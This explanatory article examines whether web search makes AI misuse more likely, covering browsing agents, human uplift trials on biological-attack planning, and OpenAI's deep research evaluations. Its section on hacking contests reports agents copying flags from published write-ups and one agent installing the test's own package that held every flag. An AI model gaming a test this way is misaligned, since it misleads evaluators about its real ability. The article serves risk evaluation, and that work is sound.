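# AI models with web search and dangerous knowledge: what search access changes about misuse

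## How a model with web search finds technical information

Developers train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on very large amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. What the model can state about the world from these parameters alone, with no outside text, is its stored knowledge. Most leading chatbots can also use a search engine, open web pages and read them. What a model takes from a page it has opened is retrieved knowledge. The page's text enters the model's context, the working text it uses to compose its next words, but doesn't change its parameters.

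Browsing matters for safety because much technical information is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A laboratory method for studying a virus can help a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, and a published description of a software flaw helps people fix it or exploit it. AI developers try to limit what their models will explain about such subjects, and some remove hazardous documents from the training text. A model with a browser can still look up what it didn't learn in training, but anyone could already have read the same pages on the web. Whether search access makes misuse more likely to succeed therefore depends partly on how these models search and partly on what people can do without them.

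### The browsing loop

The simplest way to give a model outside text is a single lookup. In retrieval-augmented generation, as *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) describes it, a search system adds fresh web text to the model's context for the model to use in its answer. A browsing agent is a model that takes many steps on its own towards a goal, deciding after each page what to look for next. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into planning the queries, acquiring information, managing the notes made so far, and writing an answer with its sources.

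A model needs only a few tools to search the web. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a search tool that returns titles, addresses and short excerpts, a fetch tool that returns the text of one page, and a command to stop. *OpenResearcher* (2026) adds a tool for finding a passage inside a long document. The model writes a request for a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. Developers can also train a model to browse well. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for the company's research agent, describes how the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores its answers.

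In a harmless hypothetical example, the owner of a Japanese synthesiser discontinued in the 1980s asks a model with web search how to repair it. One of the instrument's six voices goes silent after twenty minutes of playing.

The model first splits the request into smaller questions: which circuit carries a single voice, which part of it fails with heat, whether anyone still makes that part, and what could replace it. Shi and colleagues distinguish plans whose questions can run in parallel from plans in which each question depends on the previous answer. Much of this repair has to be done in order, since nobody can look for a substitute before knowing which part has failed. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research agent for independent research groups keeps its plan as an explicit list of questions, each with a status (open, resolved or unresolvable), notes and pointers to the evidence. An earlier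 version had no list, and its model fell into long, repetitive runs of tool calls.

The model then writes its search queries. The owner would probably type something like "synth one voice goes quiet". The model has learned in training that a likely cause is the voltage-controlled amplifier, the circuit that sets a voice's loudness, and that documents on a Japanese machine may exist in Japanese. So it searches in two languages and uses technicians' vocabulary. Models generally draw on stored knowledge in this way when they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from a page it had read.

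A search returns perhaps ten results, and the model picks which to open. One might be a scan of a device's service manual. The model finds the pages on the amplifier and extracts the voltage a technician should measure at a certain point and the part number of the chip. *MuninAI* points out that if the model discards the one document that holds the answer, the final report will not show that anything was lost.

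The part number is the manufacturer's own and no shop lists it, but it is a far better search term than anything the owner began with. It leads to a forum post where a repairer says the chip is the same as a standard one still on sale, except that two pins are swapped. Someone else in the thread insists that the standard chip fits as it is, and the model has no reason to prefer either post. *MuninAI* has its agent show such disagreements to the reader, because an agent that silently averages conflicting values, or picks one, will mislead. In this case, another search finds a hobbyist's page in Japanese with photographs of two versions of the circuit board. The page gives the serial number at which the factory switched versions, which shows that both people on the forum were right about their own machines.

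The model then writes that the owner's synthesiser has the early board, judging by its serial number, so the replacement chip needs its two pins swapped. It adds that the owner should first measure the voltage to make sure that the amplifier is at fault. It ends with links to the manual, the forum and the Japanese page, none of which contains the whole answer.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes this loop in general terms. At each step, the agent has a state made up of its current plan, the evidence so far and its drafts. It uses that state to choose whether to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. The output updates the state before the next choice, and the agent writes the report from the final state. An early mistake can therefore affect many later steps. If the model had misread the part number in the blurred scan, every later query would have been about the wrong chip.

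### Stored and retrieved knowledge compared

Models have broad stored knowledge, but they know much less about subjects that few people have written about. *DeepStress* (2026) tested several mostly small systems without their search tool. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, correctly answered 69% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set built on Wikipedia articles, but only 2% in BrowseComp-Plus, a set about facts that take long browsing to find. Larger models store more knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six of them four attempts at each question and counted any success. By this generous measure, one of them, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a well-known browsing test, without tools, so even a test designed for browsing partly measures memory. Tools still improve results considerably. On browsing questions that involve images, *UNIBROWSE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged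 38.6% when answering directly and 63.2% with a browser.

A model's stored knowledge also ends at a cutoff date. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the date is May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on its launch. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models on information past their cutoffs with 335 questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the preceding 90 days. Some of the facts came from a public register of software vulnerabilities. Eleven models scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. The result does not separate the effect of the facts being new from the effect of their being obscure, but newly disclosed software flaws are often both.

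When a model finds a fact through web search, it can link to the source, whereas a reader has to accept a fact from the model's memory or look it up elsewhere. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write reports with citations, then fetched the cited pages. For leading commercial models, about 94% or more of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the attached claim only 39% to 77% of the time. This measure is strict, because a claim fails if the evaluator is unsure, and one link at the end of a passage has to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews a 2025 benchmark that found higher citation accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search.

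A model answering from memory may invent a fact or give an outdated one. Retrieval reduces both problems but introduces others. The page may be wrong, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that misleading sources can lead a research agent to a false conclusion. The agent may also misreport what it has read. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

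Searching can make a model less accurate when it doesn't turn up relevant documents. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a working search tool but removed every document that supported the right answers from the fixed library it searched. The models averaged 6.2% accuracy, compared with 26.1% without search, because irrelevant pages drew them away from answers they could have given from memory.

Different people control a model's stored knowledge and the knowledge it retrieves. The developer mainly controls stored knowledge, for instance through data filtering, which removes documents on a hazardous subject before training. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, nobody can recall the copies. Filtering also does not stop retrieval. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without hazardous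 biology could still use it when a test supplied the text.

More parties can restrict the knowledge a model retrieves than the knowledge it learned in training, but their controls are weaker. A site owner can delete a page or block automated visitors, a search engine can drop the page from its results, and the company that runs an agent can keep a blocklist, as OpenAI did to protect personal information. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, lets owners set separate rules for crawlers that index pages for search, agents that act for a user in real time, and crawlers that collect training text (*New options to manage AI traffic*, 2026). For sites that join from 15 September 2026, the default blocks agents and training crawlers on pages that display advertisements. Because this default is aimed at advertising income, it is poorly suited to restricting hazardous technical text,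 much of which is in journals and archives. Many owners have not used even the older method, a robots.txt file in which they ask crawlers to stay away. Cloudflare found one on only about 37% of the top 10,000 domains. A page that one owner removes may also survive as a copy on another site.

### The argument that the information is already public

A person can also find anything that a browsing model finds on the open web. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that where an attacker could equip a model with a search tool, the model is likely to add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is popular for good reason, because a model that repeats the first page of search results gives an attacker nothing new, and an evaluation that only records whether the model produced hazardous text won't show that. The argument is weakest where it assumes that a person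 who could find the information would have found it, understood it and used it in the time available, and the replies all challenge that assumption.

A rough comparison in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that models are much better than people at finding obscure information when memory can help them, but only slightly better, if at all, when it cannot. Annotators with ordinary web search, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the newer ones, where memory could not help the models. The eleven models averaged 51% to 77% on BrowseComp and 28% to 43% on the newer set. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the newer set excluded any question that one of three annotators solved within half an hour. The models tested date from the spring of 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later Opus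 5 scored 90.8% in agentic search, though memory may have contributed to that score too.

A model can also keep searching for longer than most people would. *LiveBrowseComp* allowed its agents 250 steps per question. Reading more doesn't necessarily improve a model's understanding, however, and Onweller and colleagues found that longer searches lowered accuracy.

Combining sources may matter more than any single source. OpenAI makes this point about personal data. Details such as an address or an old interest reveal little separately, but together they can give an unexpectedly full picture of someone's life. Technical facts can combine in the same way, as the synthesiser's part number, pins and serial number did. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main answer to the argument that the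 information is already public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They argue that a model may reduce the time, skill, judgment or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down.

A model can also tailor its answer to a user's specific problem. The owner of the synthesiser needed to know that two pins had to be swapped on the machine with that serial number. With a search engine, readers have to apply general information to their own case, and they may lack the expertise to do it. Even those with the expertise may benefit, because an agent can do in minutes what would have taken them an evening.

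These are reasons to expect an effect, but they do not measure one. Model errors weaken all of them, especially for novices, who are the least able to notice when a citation does not support its claim. Some of the reasons also do not depend on search, since a model without a browser can explain a manual and adapt its instructions to a particular machine if the user pastes in the right page.

### Uplift and the three comparisons

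The dispute becomes testable once both sides agree on a quantity. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with AI help, compared with the same person without it:

Uplift = P(success with AI and internet) − P(success with internet only)

Uplift is the success rate of people using the model minus the success rate of people using only the internet. The argument that the information is already public is a claim that this internet-only baseline is high. Uplift is zero if people with a search engine would have succeeded just as often, and negative if the model misleads people so that they succeed less often. A difference in percentage points also doesn't show the proportional change. Rises from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 52% are both two points, but the first triples the number of successes.

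Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute was referring to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied the term to differences between versions of a model. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, stay close to the formula, defining material uplift relative to public tools such as standard internet search, open literature and community forums.

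Researchers can't let participants carry out an attack to see whether it succeeds, so Gupta and colleagues had experts grade written plans instead. One group of non-experts planned with the model from the start, and the others used only a search engine. Some of the search-only group revised their plans with the model on a second day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time.

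Experiments on browsing make three kinds of comparison, and their results are easy to confuse. The cheapest to run compares a model with browsing to the same model without it, and needs no human participants. The *UNIBROWSE* figures come from this kind of comparison, as do OpenAI's tests of its research agent on hazardous subjects. In OpenAI's tests, a score can also rise because the model has found the test's answers online. These comparisons measure how browsing changes the model's performance, but not whether it would help a person do better.

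A second design compares people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet, which measures uplift as the formula defines it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, some beginners had ChatGPT o1 and the internet while others had only the internet, and researchers observed them attempting a common laboratory procedure. Keeping AI out of the control group in such studies is becoming harder, because search engines now include AI-written answers in their results and participants can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of this kind, notes that some researchers therefore try to limit the control group to "2023 level online resources".

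Even a clean result of this sort does not reveal what the browser contributed, because the AI group received a model's stored knowledge, its explanations and its searching all at once. To isolate search access, an experiment has to compare people who have a browsing model with people who have the same model without browsing, and leave everyone their own web browser. The total then splits into two parts:

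P(browsing AI and internet) − P(internet only) = [P(browsing AI and internet) − P(non-browsing AI and internet)] + [P(non-browsing AI and internet) − P(internet only)]

Suppose that 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% when they also have a model that can't browse, and 34% when the model can browse. The total uplift is 14 points, and search access accounts for 4 of them. If the middle figure were different, search could account for nearly all of the 14 points or none of them, so the total alone doesn't show how much search contributes. The model's own improvement from browsing doesn't show this either, because users can sometimes do the searching themselves. In the synthesiser case, an owner with a non-browsing model could download the English manual and paste in the relevant page, but would have had no reason to look for the Japanese page.

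## The first comparisons of a chatbot with the internet alone, 2023 to 2024

Long before chatbots, governments wondered how much an outsider could do with public sources. In spring 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and later a third, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature alone. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published surviving records of this Nth Country Experiment, the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions would not give anything away. By April 1967 they had a design, and one of them later recalled a senior colleague saying that it would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubts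 that this proves much. Censors removed most of the technical assessment from the released report, and in what remains, the laboratory's reviewers call the designers' confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. The experiment suggests that able people can get far in designing a weapon from public sources. It did not test whether they could obtain the nuclear material, for which the laboratory assumed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, or whether they had the practical skill to build the weapon. All three men ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, so the experiment did not test novices, and it had no comparison group.

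The earliest chatbot study had no comparison group. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training test how much chatbots could help them plan a biological attack, and concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) object that nobody checked what such students could have found on their own on the internet. Researchers at RAND introduced this internet-only baseline to the field, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta soon used it too.

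### RAND's red-team exercise

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker to find out what a real one could do. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, wrote four scenarios with different kinds of attacker and gave each one to three teams. One team had only the internet. The other two also had an unnamed language model from summer 2023, which RAND called either LLM A or LLM B. Of the twelve main teams, four had no model and eight had one. Each team had three members, ideally a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours planning the attack over seven weeks.

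Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They judged separately whether the biology was feasible and whether the attackers could carry out the operation. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This keeps a high score on one measure from making up for a very low score on the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.

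The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams, at 3.64, and teams with LLM B did worse, at 2.96. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no plan reached the 7 points that counted as satisfactory.

The chat logs and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but slowly and in small pieces, and its users had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capability of the models of 2023. The refusals weaken this conclusion because they show little about what the model could have answered, and RAND tested no model without safeguards.

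Three extra teams, outside the main comparison, showed how much a plan's score depended on the people who wrote it. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Even with a model, they received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all fifteen teams. RAND added the third team partway through because the others were struggling to get useful answers from the models. Its members were highly experienced with language models, and it received the highest score, 5.24. However, its plan skipped the final discussion among the experts, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's success turned out to come from reading the academic literature diligently and interpreting it well, rather than from its skill with models. Its members found and read that literature themselves, which a browsing agent now does for its user.

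### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested individuals instead of teams and set them narrower tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and every participant did one research task for each stage. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody could combine the answers. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Members of the internet-only group faced disqualification for using any AI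 tool, including the AI answers in a search engine.

The study had five measures: accuracy (whether an answer contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the necessary detail), innovation, time taken, and how difficult the participants found the task. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. There was no clear change in the other three measures. OpenAI notes that the gain in completeness may partly be due to longer answers, since a model writes out details that a person may find but not record.

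The two groups used different models, which may partly explain why experts seem to benefit more than students in these figures. The experts had a helpful-only version of GPT-4, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI also warns against comparing the groups because its students were older and more experienced than it had intended. The grading may have hidden some differences as well. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so someone with one early mistake could score about as low as someone who knew nothing.

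The study also gave some support to the argument that the information is already public. OpenAI concluded from the participants' search histories that hazardous protocols were easier to find with an ordinary search engine than it had expected. Since biological attacks have still been rare, OpenAI argues that attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise than by a lack of information. Participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, so the model partly replaced their searching.

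### The dispute over statistical significance

One group may outscore another because it happens to contain more capable people. A significance test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. In RAND's main comparison it was 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost two times in three.

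OpenAI also had to account for making many comparisons. It tested five measures on five tasks for both groups, which makes 50 tests. If the model had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.001. After its correction, OpenAI found no significant difference, but it added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so needed no correction.

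The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks the footnote contains the real result. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one succeeds. He says OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test and no correction to answer it. Marcus also points to the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's threshold for concern. More experts reached it with GPT-4 than without on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were a coin toss. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it.

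Marcus has a good case on the main test, because total accuracy is the natural summary of what the study was about. His other evidence is weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so a few unusually strong biologists in one group could have put it ahead on several tasks at once. The task results are therefore not independent, as flips of separate coins would be. The formulation result rests on only five people who succeeded. If those successes had been split at random between the two groups, the group with GPT-4 would have had at least four of them about 17% of the time. Even the test of total accuracy would be more convincing if OpenAI had committed to it before collecting the data, and Marcus asks for a larger study with a single preregistered test.

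OpenAI described the uplift as "at most" mild, but it also wrote that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats. It warned that the usual statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field missing a real effect may be much worse.

### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant may be as compatible with a sizeable effect as with no effect. Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect the 0.22 points they observed. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects the data leave open, from −1.2 to +0.8 points. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average score of the internet-only plans by almost a quarter. The exercise is therefore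 good evidence against a large benefit from those two models, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

RAND acknowledges in its report that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". According to Walsh, RAND was less careful in its press release, where it stated that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh objects that RAND had measured only the writing of plans. OpenAI's study has the same limitation, since it measured access to information and not success in a laboratory.

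Developers still draw conclusions about uplift from small samples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the AI company Reflection in which 20 participants planned with either the company's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Twenty people are too few to establish that, and a comparison between two models can't show whether either is better than the internet alone.

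The early null results are more persuasive together than any one would be alone, but they were not fully independent. Peppin and colleagues note that Gryphon Scientific took part in the studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also had trouble establishing the result of Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3. They record "minor uplift" of unclear significance, while Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's trial from that year, which had 30 experts in three groups, as showing no significant uplift.

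### Whether the models could browse

OpenAI says its participants used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools for security reasons, and that browsing could have made the model noticeably more useful. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether RAND's models could browse. Their teams used a custom chat interface, and an article by the IET, a professional body for engineers, reports that the researchers reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In 2023 an API normally gave access to the model alone, so RAND's models probably had no web search.

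OpenAI's study therefore measured what a non-browsing model adds to a person's own use of the internet. The model contributed stored knowledge and explanations, and the participants did all the searching. The results do not show how much search access would have added, but it might have helped with some of the problems users met. The helpful-only GPT-4 sometimes cited sources that did not exist, and the teams with LLM B spent time checking its claims against the web. A browsing model could have done that checking for them, though not always reliably. Search access would not have stopped LLM A from refusing.

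*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta had teams of two spend six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDF files and run code. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift over the internet alone, either overall or for each of the two model sizes. Because no team had Llama 3 without search, the trial could not show what search contributed.

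The RAND and OpenAI results no longer describe newer models. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its own safety framework. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Laboratory trials such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) have since tested the physical work that the early studies left out.

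## OpenAI's deep research: the same tests with browsing on and off

In February 2025, OpenAI gave the model that powers deep research, its research agent, the same tests with browsing on and off. The tests involved no human participants. None of the early trials had compared the same model with and without web search.

OpenAI launched the deep research agent in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a user types one question and the agent searches for 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes through hundreds of sources, before it returns a report with citations. At launch, it ran on an early version of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had adapted for browsing. The agent reads text, images and PDF files, and can write and run code to analyse data, though the code can't reach the internet. By February 2026 it ran on GPT-5.2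 and users could have it search particular websites, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*.

For the system card, OpenAI tested a research version of the model, without the final safety training, and the version it released to the public. The released version gives a better comparison of browsing on and off, because in the hacking tests OpenAI adjusted the research version's settings and tools to improve its results only for the runs without browsing. A gap between the research version's scores with and without browsing could therefore come from that adjustment.

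### Small gains in biology

Most of the biology tests were proxy evaluations, which use harmless questions to test skills similar to those needed for misuse. One used 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a published set about common laboratory protocols, with the multiple-choice options removed by OpenAI. Each question presents a protocol with a serious error and describes the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the protocol. The released model scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, a difference of about one question. Nineteen scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42%.

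This result is the card's best evidence that browsing added little, because correct versions of common published protocols are likely to be online. The model still failed almost three quarters of the questions, so lack of access to the text was probably not its main problem. It may also have used the pages it opened poorly. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, an article on the *LiveBrowseComp* study, reports that search agents used relevant evidence less than a third of the time when it appeared in their results.

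The differences were similar on two other published tests. On BioLP-Bench, which has 800 questions about errors in 11 laboratory protocols, the scores with and without browsing were 2 points apart. On 1,520 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model scored 90% with browsing and 87% from memory, which left little room for browsing to improve the score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models are also close to a perfect score on most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

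OpenAI also used a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others depend on having tried the procedure. OpenAI reports a 4-point gain from browsing, but it lists the scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which in that order would be a 4-point loss. The order is probably a mistake, because OpenAI calls the difference an uplift. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini two months later, OpenAI (2025) found a 7-point gain for o3 on this set and none for o4-mini.

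Gains of 4 and 7 points are surprising on questions whose answers are supposed to be missing from the web. Some of this know-how may be online after all, or the model may find enough background to rule out wrong options. Gains from ruling out options would be worth less in practice, because a person in a laboratory has no list of options to choose from.

The clearest legitimate benefit from browsing was in virology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 unpublished questions about experiments that had gone wrong, many of which depend on images. With browsing, the released model scored 55% and the research version 62%, compared with an average of 40% for people. OpenAI says that browsing raised scores because the model found useful information, and that the model could not have found the answers themselves, but its text gives no figure for the gain. Questions of this kind are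 hard to answer by searching alone. On a virology test whose answers are also meant to be absent from the internet, Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The long-form questions about the five stages of making a biological threat were the closest to misuse. The released model refused them and scored 0% for every physical step, so its results do not show what browsing added. The research version, tested without browsing, scored above 20% in each category. Outside biosecurity experts also questioned the research version about designing new threats. They found that o1 was good at collecting biological knowledge, while deep research could connect distant sources and apply them in new ways. None of deep research's answers was both novel and technically feasible. This comparison is relevant to the idea that models help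 by combining sources, but o1 was an older model, so browsing may not explain the difference.

OpenAI concluded that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It rated the risk Medium, one level below the High rating it later gave to ChatGPT agent.

Browsing brought only small gains in biology, but it appears to help more when the answer is a published fact. PersonQA is a set of factual questions about people, many of which are easy to look up. Deep research answered 86% of them correctly, while OpenAI reports 59% for o3. The two results come from different versions of o3, and OpenAI doesn't say in the later card whether o3 could browse in this test. It attributes o4-mini's lower score partly to less world knowledge, which suggests that both models answered from memory. If so, browsing added something like 27 points.

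### The hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide a secret string (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants break in to find it. OpenAI gave the model more than 100 public challenges from such contests and a computer with common security tools installed. An in-house security expert at OpenAI sorted the challenges by the skill they required, from high school to professional level.

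The model made 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI's main measure, pass@12, is the share of challenges the model solves at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI also reported pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, for the released model with browsing.

| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | 1 attempt, browsing | 1 attempt, browsing, runs with hints or solutions removed |
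|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Over 12 attempts, browsing seems to add 10, 36 and 23 points. But contestants often publish write-ups of old challenges, and OpenAI found many runs in which the model took crucial steps or the whole flag from these write-ups. This is browsing contamination, where a model scores higher on a test because it found the answers or hints online.

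Allowing 12 attempts makes the problem worse. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success in 12) = 1 − (1 − p)^12

If the model can never solve a certain challenge by itself but finds the write-up in one attempt out of ten, it will appear to solve that challenge about 72% of the time when given 12 attempts. OpenAI used single attempts in its contamination analysis for a different reason, which was that some challenges had fewer than 12 valid runs left after it removed the contaminated ones.

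After the removal, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error at every level. OpenAI concluded that contamination explained most of the gain and that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability. That conclusion is reasonable for the college and professional levels, where the scores fell by about 18 and 12 points, but the results don't establish that browsing had no effect. OpenAI calculated its margins by resampling the model's attempts while treating the set of challenges as fixed, and it warns that this can understate the uncertainty for small sets.

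The result also depends on how the evaluator treats contaminated runs. Suppose 57 of 100 runs succeed, and in 30 of those the model had found a hint or solution. If the evaluator discards the 30, the score is 27 out of 70, or 39%. These numbers match the college result, so roughly three in ten college runs were probably contaminated, or more if some of the contaminated runs failed. If the evaluator counts the 30 as failures instead, the score is 27%. The evaluator could also block the leaked pages and run the 30 again. If the model then solved half of them by itself, the score would be 42%.

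Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those challenges as on the rest, but a famous challenge with many write-ups could be unusually easy or hard. Rerunning the tests avoids this assumption. When Anthropic found 11 contaminated answers in a browsing test of Claude Opus 4.6, it blocked the leaks and repeated the questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right.

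When Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to another hacking agent in *CTFusion*, its score on an older set of challenges rose similarly, from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they counted 71 cases of the agent using existing solutions, and in 63 of these it copied the flag directly. Once, it installed the test's own software package, which contained every flag. They also entered agents in five live contests, for which nobody had yet published solutions. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the older ones, although the live challenges may also have been harder.

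In other tests, contamination explains less of the gain from search. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three research agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking that site lowered the overall scores only modestly, while turning search off cut one agent's score to about a third. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave 149 medical questions from the same exam to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba. It scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. They estimated that contamination added about 4 points, less than half of the gain.

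### Finding and preventing contamination

Wang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of contamination. In the mildest, a search result only points to the test, for instance through a web address that contains its name. In the next, the agent opens a page with the wording of the question or the article it came from, but no answer. In the most serious, the page has both the question and its answer. Their software detects contamination through web addresses, long stretches of shared text, and checks by another language model. Compared with human labels on one of their tests, the language model checks found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

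The middle category is hard to judge. If someone wrote a test question from a journal article, an agent that finds the article has done what a good researcher would do. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with the hacking contests. In some runs, the model came across partial write-ups or a challenge's source code without looking for a solution. In others, it found write-ups of different challenges, which OpenAI thinks should not count as contamination.

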